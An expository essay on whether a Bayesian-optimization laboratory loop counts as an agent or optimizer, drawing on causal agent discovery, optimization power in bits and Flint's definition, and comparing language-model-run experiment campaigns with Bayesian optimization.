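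An appendix to Kenton and colleagues' paper supports this way of including the history. It treats a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The diagram starts with two rounds, with the policy in round 2 depending on the choice and reward in round 1. Kenton and colleagues then remove round 1's choice and reward, which leaves a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the later policy. After they merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, Algorithm 2 finds one agent that pursues the reward. Everitt pointed Carey to this appendix as a natural way to divide the variables of a repeated game. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) presents both the step-by-step and the merged diagram of a bandit algorithm, and compares them to Dennett's physical and intentional stances.

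Kenton wrote in the online discussion that he had no results yet, but expected the presence of agency to survive when a modeller merges variables into coarser ones. The loop appears to be a counterexample, because a detailed diagram of the campaign, with the record as an input to each choice, contains ten fixed rules and no agent, while the coarser diagram contains one agent.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that fixed low-level rules can't produce a non-trivial agent in a coarser model that keeps the rules' inputs distinct. An agent counts as non-trivial only if its behaviour changes when other mechanisms do. This excludes variables that qualify as agents only because their supposed utility is constant, which makes every behaviour equally good. The proof doesn't cover Case B, because Case B drops the earlier readings, which are the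 rules' inputs.

Kenton expected the number of agents to be less robust than their presence, and the paper's actor-critic example shows why. An actor picks an action using the output of a critic, which tries to predict the reward. The detailed diagram contains two agents, neither of which directly maximizes the reward, while the coarse diagram contains one agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse description is a valid summary of the detailed one. An optimizer is similarly divided into a surrogate that predicts readings and a selection rule that acts on the predictions, so a more detailed version of Case B might also contain two agents.

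### Yield as a means to a good reading

The terminal-arrow test can also identify what the agent in Case B pursues. To check whether yield matters for its own sake, an experimenter stops yield from affecting the reading and then changes the chemistry. Suppose the instrument breaks and returns exactly 65 for every sample. With the surrogate from the running example, the loop tests each temperature twice and recommends temperature 1, whether the material is the original, the swapped one or any other. The loop no longer responds to the chemistry, so the arrow from $\tilde{Y}$ isn't terminal and the agent pursues yield only as a means.

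The reading has no further effects in the model, so its arrow passes the same check automatically. The loop also responds to how the instrument works. If a sign error turned every reading $r$ into $120 - r$, the loop would recommend temperature 1 or 3, where this material does worst. Its utility is therefore the reading. The laboratory wants yield and gets it only as long as the instrument tracks yield.

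The arrow from the reading must also pass the other check, in which the recipe has no effect and every temperature gives the same yield. An agent then has no reason to change its recommendation when the instrument changes, and under the third assumption it won't. The loop doesn't fully satisfy this assumption. If the instrument reads about 50 for every sample, the loop immediately tries all five temperatures and recommends each about one time in five. If it reads about 70, the loop may keep repeating the temperatures it tried first and run out of budget before it reaches temperature 2, so it recommends temperature 2 less often. Algorithm 1 would count this difference as a response and remove the terminal label. The loop counts as an agent in Case B only if the experimenter ignores such unmotivated shifts.

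The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Another of Kenton and colleagues' appendices illustrates this with the blueprint for a thermometer ($B$), the finished thermometer ($T$) and whether its reading is correct ($C$). In the full model, $B \to T \to C$, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the modeller omits correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility, as if the designer wanted that kind of thermometer for its own sake.

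As with the thermometer, the loop's labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the reading, yield has no further effects in the model, so its arrow becomes terminal and yield becomes the utility. If the modeller leaves out the recipe instead, yield becomes a decision with the reading as its utility, because reversing the instrument would change which yields the campaign produces. The modeller could also add the number that the software stores in its record, which might differ from the reading because of a faulty unit conversion. The loop responds to the stored number, so that number becomes the utility and the reading becomes a means.

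However, the loop can also affect things downstream of its utility. If yield also determines how long a battery lasts, and the loop never receives data on battery life, changing how yield affects battery life doesn't change the recommendation, so battery life is neither a utility nor a means. A modeller who leaves out the reading might reasonably say that the loop pursues yield, but if the model includes yield, the modeller could not say that the loop pursues battery life. According to the abstract of the journal version of Kenton and colleagues' paper, the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

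### The fixed grid passes too

If the material's behaviours at temperatures 2 and 4 are swapped, the fixed grid's recommendation will usually move from 4 to 2 as well. If the instrument returns the same number for every sample, the recommendation no longer depends on the chemistry. So the grid, together with whoever or whatever picks the best reading, is also an agent whose utility is the reading.

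The grid even passes the check that the loop failed, because when all five temperatures give the same yield, each has a one-in-five chance of producing the highest reading, whether the instrument reads about 50 or about 70. Random search passes for the same reason. The robot with a prewritten list of temperatures passes if someone chooses its recommendation based on the readings, and fails if the recommendation was also written in advance.

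These methods pass because the test covers only the final recommendation. If $X$ is instead the tenth experiment, swapping the material moves the loop's choice from temperature 4 to temperature 2, while the grid's choice stays the same and random search still chooses at random. If the surrogate's settings are fixed, this version also excludes the three campaigns in which Gongora and colleagues always tested the most uncertain design, because a Gaussian process then computes its uncertainty from where the measurements lie, regardless of the readings.

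Programs simpler than Bayesian optimization also pass the test. A crude program that tries each temperature once and then repeats whichever gave the highest reading would also change its tenth experiment if the readings were different. Looking at experiments instead of recommendations shows whether readings affect what the system does next, which they can do without a surrogate or an acquisition function.

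### Ten experiments are too few for a best response

The second assumption requires the best possible response to every change, and a loop with ten experiments can miss even a very large change. Suppose temperature 1 yields 70, the others yield 60, and every reading equals the yield. After the first experiment, repeating temperature 1 scores 0.64 and an untried temperature scores 0.40, so the loop repeats temperature 1. It runs temperature 1 nine times before an untried temperature scores slightly higher, and then uses its last experiment on temperature 5. Raising the yield at temperature 2 from 60 to 90 changes nothing in the campaign. The loop still recommends temperature 1 and misses a gain of 20, which the fixed grid would have found. With more experiments, the loop would have reached temperature 2 at the thirteenth.

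Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a policy after learning has converged, which strictly takes infinitely many trials. Hammond and colleagues offer a weaker standard for agents that can't compute or learn enough to be optimal. The agent only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected utility. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their own definition of an agent can use the same standard.

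A simpler campaign shows what $\varepsilon$ might look like. Someone tests two temperatures five times each, with the usual noise of 4, and recommends the one with the higher average. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $s = 4\sqrt{2/5} \approx 2.53$. If the true yields differ by $\Delta$, the expected loss is

$$\Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta/s).$$

Small differences cause little loss and the averages usually reveal large ones, so the loss peaks at about 0.43, when $\Delta$ is about 1.9. This campaign therefore meets the weaker standard with $\varepsilon = 0.43$, and four times as many readings would halve $\varepsilon$. The ten-experiment loop has no such guarantee, because the yield at an untried temperature could be arbitrarily high. A guarantee would require a limit on which materials the experimenter may use.

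The test may still detect an agent that fails to choose the best response. Kenton and colleagues say that Algorithm 2 can find a decision without the full assumptions, as long as some available change alters the best policy and the system can respond to that change. Swapping temperatures 2 and 4 is such a change. However, without the full assumptions, the algorithm may also label non-agents as agents.

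Another option is to score how well an agent description predicts the responses. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that pollution never changed, this cut the error by 88.6 per cent when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9.3 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided. A laboratory could run thousands of simulated campaigns with different materials and measure how well the description "recommends the temperature with the highest expected reading" predicts what the loop does. Unlike MEG, this would score the loop on how it responds to changes the experimenter makes.

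### Functional agency

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns Kenton and colleagues' definition into a graded one called functional agency. A system must generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and, when that relationship changes, adapt its behaviour to maintain or improve its performance.

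Each condition has three levels. Actions can be reactive (based only on the latest observation), stateful (based on a summary of the past) or epistemic (based on flexible knowledge and beliefs). A model of outcomes can contain associations, the effects of interventions, or counterfactuals about what would have happened otherwise. Adaptation is contextual if the system uses what has happened so far without changing its rule, parametric if it adjusts the rule's parameters, and reflective if it can revise its whole approach. Miehling and colleagues grade the first four systems below, and the last two rows extend their scheme to the running example.

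| System | Actions | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | reactive | none | none |
| Language model | stateful | association | contextual |
| Robotic gripper | stateful | intervention | parametric |
| Human | epistemic | counterfactual | reflective |
| Optimizer with fixed settings | stateful | intervention | contextual |
| Optimizer that refits its settings | stateful | intervention | parametric |

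The optimizer's outcome model is its surrogate, which predicts the reading a given recipe would produce. Contextual adaptation is enough for some functional agency, and Miehling and colleagues count as adaptation what Case A treats as a fixed rule with a changing input. An optimizer with fixed settings therefore has some functional agency even in a single experiment, where Kenton and colleagues' algorithms find no agent.

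Functional agency also distinguishes the loop from the fixed grid, which has a list of readings but no model of what an untried recipe would do. This distinction is easily lost, though, because fitting a Gaussian process to the grid's results, as Gongora and colleagues did, gives the grid an outcome model too.

Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as autonomy in choosing the means to a goal, and treat the ability to generate one's own goals as a stronger condition. The loop in the running example picks its own temperatures, but people chose the property it measures.

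## Optimization power: how rare a result the loop achieves

Kenton and colleagues' causal test depends on how a system responds when the world changes. Another approach is to consider only the result and estimate how unlikely it would have been to do that well without optimization. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed expressing this improbability in bits.

### From ranks to bits

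The observer has to supply a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a measure, which sets how much of the space each outcome takes up. If there are finitely many outcomes and each counts equally, the optimization power of an outcome $x$ is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of outcomes}}.$$

An outcome in the top half has at least one bit of optimization power, and each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

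The running example is too small to score highly, since recommending the best of five temperatures is worth only 2.3 bits. Suppose instead that a loop chooses among 10,000 recipes and, after 20 experiments, recommends the tenth best. Ten recipes are at least that good, so the result is worth

$$\log_2 \frac{10{,}000}{10} \approx 10.0 \text{ bits}.$$

The calculation uses the recipes' true ranks, which a real laboratory doesn't know. If the observer ranks recipes by their readings instead, some of the bits will reflect lucky noise.

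*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the plain count with a default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if nobody optimizes. Ten bits means that a result at least this good had about a 1 in 1,000 chance under the default. In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that someone who knows how an optimizer works will expect its results, so no result would count as improbable. Another answered that the measure deliberately excludes this knowledge, and that what matters is how surprising the result would be without an optimizer. A third thought that finding the right default was practically the whole problem.

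A single random recipe is a rather weak default for the loop, because even an unintelligent method could try 20. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that his measure leaves out the number of trials. The best of 20 random draws from 10,000 recipes ranks about 476th on average, which is worth 4.4 bits, so the loop beats random search by about 5.6 bits. Alternatively, we can treat the 20 random draws as the default. They have a 2.0 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten best recipes, which is equivalent to 5.7 bits.

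*Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages bits instead of ranks when outcomes are uncertain. With this method, random search averages 5.2 bits, because a few lucky campaigns rank very high, and the loop's surplus falls to 4.8 bits. In the running example, the same correction removes nearly all the bits. Ten random experiments without noise would find temperature 4 about 89 per cent of the time, so recommending it is worth only 0.16 bits.

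### How much the people contributed

Suppose people chose the 10,000 recipes from a million, using their knowledge of chemistry to discard the other 99 per cent, and the ten best of the million were among those they kept. The loop's recipe is then the tenth best of a million, which is 16.6 bits of optimization power.

| Contribution | Bits |
|---|---|
| People cut a million recipes to 10,000 | 6.6 |
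| Trying 20 of those at random | 4.4 |
| Choosing which 20 to try | 5.6 |
| Total | 16.6 |

An observer who starts from the million recipes sees that people supplied 40 per cent of the total before the first experiment. Starting from the 10,000 leaves out that contribution, shown in the first row, and credits the loop with everything else.

The people's cut contributes those 6.6 bits only because it kept the best recipes. If they had cut the list at random, the tenth best of the remaining 10,000 would rank around 1,000th in the million, so the total would be about 10 bits and the cut would have contributed nothing. A bad cut can contribute a negative amount. If the tenth best remaining recipe ranked only 5,000th in the million, the total would be 7.6 bits and the cut would have contributed −2.3 bits.

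Human knowledge can also enter through the surrogate, and counting recipes doesn't reveal it. Adesiji and colleagues list a loop for designing tough structures in which the surrogate started from a computer simulation of the mechanics. The loop needed a tenth as many experiments as the same method without the simulation.

A human expert could also serve as the default. Adesiji and colleagues describe a comparison in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimizer each tried to raise the yield of a reaction, using stored results. Measured against the chemists, the optimizer started behind, because their yields were 15 per cent higher after five experiments. By the fifteenth it had overtaken them, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. Yudkowsky makes the related point that people dismiss AI because a solution that seems obvious to a human doesn't seem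 improbable, even if a random search would almost never find it.

Bits of optimization also differ from bits of information. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) explains that a single bit of observation can make arbitrarily many bits of optimization possible. For example, suppose that one recipe in 10,000 works and all the others are equally useless, but the researchers have narrowed the choice to two. If they guess, they average 6.6 bits of optimization. If they first run a yes-or-no test to find out which of the two works, they get 13.3. The one-bit test therefore gains them 6.6 bits, and it would gain them 10 if only one recipe in a million worked.

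### Acceleration factors in bits

Laboratories already measure something close to the loop's surplus. In an article from North Carolina State University, Abolhasani calls optimization efficiency one of the most important measures of a self-driving laboratory but says it lacks a concise definition. He recommends comparing the laboratory with a baseline such as random sampling. The usual comparison is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a chosen performance divided by the number the loop needs.

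If the reference is random search, the factor converts easily into bits. Adesiji and colleagues describe random search's progress by the performance it has an even chance of reaching in $n$ experiments. Let $q_n$ be the fraction of recipes that do at least that well. Then

$$(1-q_n)^n = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_n \approx \frac{0.69}{n}.$$

A loop with an acceleration factor of $A$ reaches in $n$ experiments what random search would reach in $An$. The fraction of recipes that do as well is then about $0.69/(An)$, which is $A$ times smaller, so the loop's surplus is

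$$\log_2 \frac{q_n}{q_{An}} \approx \log_2 A.$$

Random search needs 693 experiments for a 50% chance of finding one of the top ten of the invented loop's 10,000 recipes, which gives the loop a factor of about 35. This factor is equivalent to 5.1 bits, which is between the two earlier estimates of the loop's surplus.

Adesiji and colleagues list 33 published acceleration factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. Some compare a loop with a grid, a human or another optimizer. The 19 that compare a loop with random search range from 2 to 100, with a median of 5. By this conversion, those loops' surplus over random search ranged from 1 to 6.6 bits, with a median of 2.3.

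These estimates probably overstate what loops achieve in working laboratories. Only two of the 19 comparisons are listed as physical experiments, with factors of 10 and 20 (3.3 and 4.3 bits). Thirteen replayed stored measurements and four used computer models. The factor also depends on the performance target. Gongora and colleagues' comparison with their grid is listed twice, as 18 when the target is the grid's best performance and as 56.25 when the target is the best that Bayesian optimization reached within a time limit. If we treat the grid as random search, these factors convert to 4.2 and 5.8 bits.

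Gongora and colleagues' data also show that a rare result need not be much better than a common one. The loop saved many experiments, but its best design was at most about 20 per cent tougher than the reference method's best after the same number of experiments. The ratio of these two best results, called the enhancement factor, therefore reached only 1.2. Adesiji and colleagues found that enhancement factors usually peak at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable quantity and then decline, because random search gradually catches up.

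### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, focuses more on whether a system still reaches its final result after a disturbance than on how rare that result is. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it still rolls to the bottom if someone pushes it partway back up, but a satellite doesn't because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

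One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program converges to the same answer. Most software would crash or produce a wrong result.

Flint applies the definition to a closed physical system that includes both the optimizer and what it optimizes. In a laboratory, that system is the software, the equipment and the sample together. The new tests below start from the running example as it stood after the fifth experiment, and each introduces a different disturbance. The target is a final recommendation of temperature 4. Further samples at temperatures 1, 2, 3 and 5 give the same readings as in the original campaign, and samples at temperature 4 give their original readings in order, unless the disturbance changes them.

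| Disturbance | Experiments 6 to 10 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Someone changes the stored reading at temperature 1 from 57 to 75 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 4 | 4 |
| A vacuum pump fails, and every later sample reads 50 | 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 | 4 |
| The objective changes to the lowest reading | 2, 1, 3, 1, 3 | 1 |

The corrupted record, a false reading of 75, makes temperature 1 look best, so the loop tests it again. The new reading of 57 lowers temperature 1's predicted mean from 72.0 to 65.3, and temperature 4 finishes ahead at 67.1. The fixed grid would have recommended temperature 1, because the person running it picks the highest single reading. This difference comes partly from averaging, since a grid that averaged its two readings at each temperature would also have recovered from the false reading.

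The loop recovers less completely than the square-root program, which replaces a false estimate as soon as it computes a better one. The loop keeps every reading, so it can only outweigh a bad one with good ones. If a lost decimal point turned 57.0 into 570, the predicted mean for temperature 1 would still be 139 after five more readings of 57, and the loop would recommend that temperature. It would take 50 such readings to bring the mean below that of temperature 4. Even the milder error would lead the loop to recommend temperature 1 if it occurred after the tenth experiment, because the loop could not test that temperature again. Flint suggests that the definition could include a time limit, and a loop's budget sets one.

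After the pump fails, the loop still recommends temperature 4, but only because it already had two good readings there. It can't repair the pump, so every sample it makes afterwards is poor. If the target were a good sample in the oven instead of a correct recommendation, the loop would fail this test. A system that included a technician would probably pass, because the technician could repair the pump, just as Flint's builders replace a wall that someone removes overnight.

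Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a new target and leaves it just as robust. Editing the line of code that scores readings is enough to make the loop seek low ones. The loop then recommends temperature 1, which is tied for the lowest reading, and never returns to temperature 4. No comparably small change would make a ball roll to a different part of its valley. But retargetability doesn't distinguish the loop from the fixed grid, because the person choosing from the grid's results could just as easily pick the lowest.

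### Bottle caps and stuck controllers

Flint discusses two objections that Daniel Filan raised against defining optimization by its results. A bottle cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, a small part of the space they could occupy, yet nobody would call the cap an optimizer. A person without a working liver would earn less money, but the liver isn't trying to earn money. Flint answers that a capped bottle has no basin larger than its target, since a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. He thinks the question of whether the liver is an optimizer has no answer, because an optimizing system often can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

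Controllers are harder to exclude than bottle caps. A controller fixed at temperature 4 brings the oven to that temperature from any starting point, corrects any disturbance to the heat, and isn't affected by a corrupted record because it doesn't use one. If the target is temperature 4, the controller is more robust than the loop and achieves the same 2.3 bits. It fails only if the target is the best temperature for whatever material is in the oven and someone swaps the material. So the result of Flint's test depends on how the observer describes the target.

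*Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, accepts that any system with an attractor (a state towards which it settles) is optimizing, and treats agents as a more interesting special case. A reviewer of Flint's essay said it leaves out learning, and proposed the formula "agency = optimization + learning". In this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer warned that a definition without learning would put runaway global warming in the same class as dangerous AI. Unlike the stuck controller, the loop learns in this sense, because it finds the best temperature for more than one material.

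One-step solutions create the opposite problem. If a chemist had an exact formula for how the material responds to heat, a program could solve it for the best temperature on the first try. The program would get full credit under Yudkowsky's measure, but it is harder to fit into Flint's definition because there is no series of attempts to disturb. The computer does pass through intermediate states while it calculates, but overwriting one of them would normally produce a wrong answer.

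Kenton and colleagues object that Flint doesn't say which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. They doubt that retargetability settles the question, because changing almost any variable changes the distribution of outcomes. In the running example, editing the objective can change the final recommendation, but so can swapping the material or reversing the instrument's scale. Flint would probably accept this, since he doesn't expect such a division to exist in general, but his definition therefore can't locate the agent in a laboratory.

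### The search for a better measure

Yudkowsky's count depends on how finely someone has divided the space. If the laboratory replaces each of its ten best recipes with 100 near-identical variants, the space grows to 10,990 recipes, about a thousand of them excellent. The recipe that scored 10.0 bits now scores about 3.5, although the material hasn't changed.

The count also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. For example, suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A loop that always achieves the middle outcome has an average utility of 3 and an optimization power of 0.58 bits. A loop that achieves the best outcome half the time and the worst outcome the other half has an average utility of only 2, but its expected optimization power is higher, at 0.79 bits.

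Rankings are also awkward to combine. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that one can't add the ranks of successive states, only pick one of them, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. In the running example, the highest and the median both give temperature 4, while the lowest gives one of the worst temperatures. The ordering doesn't determine which of these describes the campaign.

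*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to use utilities instead. Its measure takes the average gain over the worst outcome expected under the default, and finds the fraction of that gain that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose the true values at the five temperatures are 57, 60, 57, 67 and 63. Temperature 4 accounts for 10 of the 19 points above the minimum, so achieving it is worth $\log_2(19/10) \approx 0.93$ bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a value of −1,000 raises the score to 2.31 bits. The essay says that such an addition makes the measure arbitrarily low, but it actually moves the score towards Yudkowsky's figure of 2.32. An outcome that cannot happen shouldn't affect the score in either direction.

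Another option, based on an idea of John Wentworth's, turns utilities into probabilities so that maximizing utility is equivalent to shortening a description. The essay shows that an extra bit is then an extra unit of utility, so a laboratory that reported toughness in millijoules instead of joules would get 1,000 times as many bits.

The same pair of writers later listed six properties that a measure based on utility should have:

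- It changes continuously.
- Multiplying every utility by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to every utility makes no difference.
- It is zero when average utility equals the default's.
- It rises whenever average utility rises.
- The score of an uncertain result is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes.

They proved that only rescaled expected utility has all six. The last property makes the measure an average of scores for individual outcomes. The fifth makes those averages rank every gamble exactly as expected utility does, and a standard theorem of decision theory says that two scales which do this can differ only in their unit and zero point. For the running example, one such measure is the gain over a random temperature divided by the gap between the best and worst temperatures:

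$$\frac{67 - 60.8}{67 - 57} = 0.62.$$

That number is usable, but it adds little information beyond the average value. Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness ratio has the same form, with a different gap in the denominator.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the last property. It measures the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the system did, so a drastic change doesn't raise a system's score if a slight one would have been enough.

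Two other recent papers describe optimization without giving it a single score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer by how it transforms a starting distribution as its power $k$ grows. At zero power the distribution stays the same, and as $k$ increases without limit, probability concentrates on high-value states and the expected value approaches the maximum. Random search without noise behaves this way if $k$ is the number of draws after the first, so this kind of definition doesn't exclude it. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) classifies optimization by how an agent can bring order to one part of the world without reducing total entropy. One way is to release waste heat, as a laboratory oven does.

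### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that Yudkowsky's idea covers two different activities. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each and outputs one, so only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a guided missile, follows a single path and can't go back, so every action counts. Selection is fairly straightforward to measure because the options are explicit, but measuring control requires a judgement about what else the controller might have done.

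The loop does both selection and control. The campaign as a whole is selection, because the loop tests recipes and finally recommends one. But each experiment uses up part of the budget, so deciding what to test next is control. Demski notes that when tests take a lot of resources, it can be worth planning them with a model of the search space. The loop makes each of these decisions by selection, because it scores all the candidates on the surrogate and picks the one with the highest score.

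Of the 10.0 bits from earlier, 4.4 come from selection without any control, as with 20 random tries, and the other 5.6 come from controlling which recipes to try. The balance depends on the budget. If tests were free and had no noise, anyone could try all 10,000 recipes and get the maximum of 13.3 bits, so control would add nothing. If the laboratory could test only one sample, there would be no results to select from, and everything would depend on choosing that sample well. The fixed grid selects without control, since its readings affect only the final choice.

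Demski also compares the distinction to the one between map and territory. The loop's inner selection can work perfectly on the surrogate and still fail in the oven if the surrogate is wrong. The success of the outer process depends entirely on the samples it produces.

Some people would call the loop an agent because of this inner search. The essay that Demski responds to defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options scoring highly on an explicit objective, and the loop's selection rule does that. Demski thinks that a controller with an internal search is clearly agent-like, but that systems become agent-like somewhere before that point.

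In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter distinguished optimization from agency differently. Optimization needs only an ordering of world states to move up, whereas an agent needs numerical utilities because it has to choose between actions with uncertain results. The loop qualifies as an agent by this standard. In the first worked example of expected improvement, a rule based only on the chance of beating the best reading would have run candidate A, but the loop ran B because of how large the improvement might be.

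### Whether high power implies an agent

High optimization power doesn't imply agency. Testing all 10,000 recipes in alphabetical order, without noise, achieves 13.3 bits, more than the loop's 10.0, but requires no decisions after the start. Low power also doesn't rule out agency, because a laboratory with only two temperatures to choose from can't achieve more than one bit, no matter who runs it.

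Yudkowsky writes that highly optimized results are strong evidence for an optimization process, but he adds two conditions for describing a system by its goal. The gain in predictive accuracy must outweigh the complexity of stating the goal, and there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, because "it always lands heads" is simpler than "it wants to land heads" and predicts just as much. For the loop, the second condition depends on the observer, since someone with the code can predict each choice from the formula. Yudkowsky accepts this, saying that the condition is more about what the observer knows than about the physical system.

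Bits can be misleading even as evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on his essay compared them to p-values, which give the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing interesting is happening. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the result is with an optimizer than without one. If every possible optimizer achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

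Suppose that loops similar to the one with 10,000 recipes reach the top ten in 30 per cent of campaigns. Random search does so in 2 per cent, so a top-ten result favours the loop over random search by 15 to 1. But a robot working through a list copied from a successful campaign would reach the top ten every time, so the same result favours that robot over the loop by more than 3 to 1.

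## How laboratories separate optimizers from agents

In laboratory papers of 2026, "agentic" usually means that a language model chooses or supervises the experiments, and researchers compare it with Bayesian optimization as the traditional method. In *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast reactive approaches with agents that pursue long-term goals using memory and tools, and they list optimizing the discovery process among the reactive tasks. But a plain experiment loop also has a memory and adapts to its results, so the contrast must depend on something other than memory and adaptation.

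### One loop, two ways of choosing

Qin and colleagues ran two campaigns of their dye-mixing loop for each of three target absorbances, one with the Bayesian optimizer and one with a language model, Claude Opus 5, in its place. The robot, the plate reader and the budget of 48 mixtures stayed the same.

Both methods received the volumes tried so far and the three absorbances measured for each mixture, and both selected four volumes for the next mixture from the same options. The prompt called these quantities x and y and never mentioned dye, so the language model couldn't draw on what it knew about colour.

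The two systems differed in how they used the readings to choose the next mixture. The Bayesian optimizer fitted three Gaussian processes of a fixed kind and maximized expected improvement. The language model could write and run Python code, so it chose its own models and dropped them when they fitted badly. It also checked whether the instrument was drifting. It had software for Bayesian optimization but never used it for that purpose.

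| Target | Bayesian: mixtures to first match | Language model: mixtures to first match | Bayesian: best error | Language model: best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | none in 48 | 11 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

The errors are root mean squared differences from the target, in units of optical density. The language model matched every target sooner, but each method ran only one campaign per target, which is weak evidence. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would come first on all three targets a quarter of the time by chance. Qin and colleagues accept that a firmer conclusion may need more experiments.

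Much of the lead also comes from the opening. The Bayesian optimizer began with its 12 random mixtures, whereas the language model chose to start with five mixtures, an equal mix of the four liquids and then each liquid alone. The language model matched targets 1 and 3 before the Bayesian optimizer would have made its first non-random choice. After their openings, the language model needed 5 and 18 more mixtures for the first two targets and the Bayesian optimizer needed 9 and 22, so the lead shrinks from 11 mixtures to 4 in each case. This count slightly favors the Bayesian optimizer, which had data from more mixtures by then. On target 2, the Bayesian optimizer also finished with about half the language model's error.

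Target 3 is better evidence of a real difference. One of the absorbances levelled off, so a linear model failed, and the language model switched to curves that level off too. The Bayesian optimizer kept the same kind of model and settled on a narrow range of red mixtures with about three times the error. One run isn't enough to establish that the fixed model caused the larger error. Still, the ability to change the kind of model is the clearest difference between the two methods, and Miehling and colleagues would probably call it reflective adaptation.

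### A supervisor for the optimizer

*La Agente Óptima* keeps the Bayesian optimizer and puts language models in charge of it. A coordinating model discusses the aim with a scientist, and a specialist model writes a program that runs the campaign. A separate service stores the readings and computes the next recipe. The program repeats the loop by itself and alerts the coordinating model when progress needs interpretation or the campaign needs changing.

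The researchers compared this arrangement with three others on two problems. They ran each arrangement three times on each problem, with 60 evaluations per run. The first problem was the Ackley function, a mathematical test with many false peaks, scored from 0 to 1. The second was to find a high yield in a hidden table of 1,728 measured reactions.

| Arrangement | Mean final score on Ackley | Runs that reached 90 per cent yield |
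|---|---|---|
| Specialist writes the program, coordinator runs it | 0.77 | 3 of 3 |
| One model writes and runs the program | 0.56 | 3 of 3 |
| One model writes its own Bayesian optimizer | 0.41 | 1 of 3 |
| One model passes each recipe and result to and from the optimizer | 0.32 | 3 of 3 |

The Ackley score was lowest when a language model took part in every step. All four arrangements combined a language model with Bayesian optimization, so the comparison doesn't show how well either would do alone.

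The system also ran five computational searches and two in physical laboratories. One of the computational searches looked for porous materials to separate xenon from krypton, but only 420 of the 2,800 combinations in its search space could exist. When the operator asked whether to continue, the coordinating model recommended a new search space containing only valid combinations. All 50 further evaluations worked, though the best score rose only from 0.487 to 0.502.

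In a chemistry laboratory, the operator asked for a high yield under environmentally friendly conditions, and the system wrote its own formula for environmental friendliness. The best yield rose from 30 to 59 per cent over 23 experiments. A human-directed campaign with Bayesian optimization reached 71 per cent, but took 50 experiments.

A plain loop leaves both the search space and the objective to the people who set it up.

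### What the optimizer does with a failed measurement

The goal of the other physical campaign was a mixture of water, ethanol and a detergent whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. The specialist's program recorded every failed evaluation as 180°, the largest possible angle.

The first failure came when the optimizer proposed 60 per cent ethanol, which the equipment couldn't make. The resulting false reading drove the optimizer away from ethanol, and its next eight proposals stayed below 20 per cent. The operator then supplied the true limit of 50 per cent, and the specialist rebuilt the campaign without the false reading. Within two experiments, the optimizer reached 68.6° at 32 per cent ethanol. Later, two measurements in this promising region failed, and the program recorded both as 180°.

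After reviewing the results, the coordinating model determined that a failed measurement should count as missing. With the operator's approval, the specialist started a third campaign from the 18 valid readings and added a rule to retry failed measurements. Five more experiments brought the angle down to 68.1°. The coordinating model chose the last experiment itself, using the maximum of 50 per cent ethanol, and got 67.8°. It concluded that these ingredients probably couldn't reach 65°.

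The abstract of *La Agente Óptima* is only partly right that the system identified and corrected a measurement failure. The system corrected a fault in how the program recorded failures, which its own specialist had introduced. A human found the physical cause, a backlight that had shifted slightly and disrupted the image-processing software. The language model received only a missing value, and nobody told it about the backlight.

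The correction also had little measurable effect. The best angle had already fallen from 71.4° to 68.6° before it, and the further 0.9° improvement is smaller than the 2.2° spread between three measurements of the same mixture.

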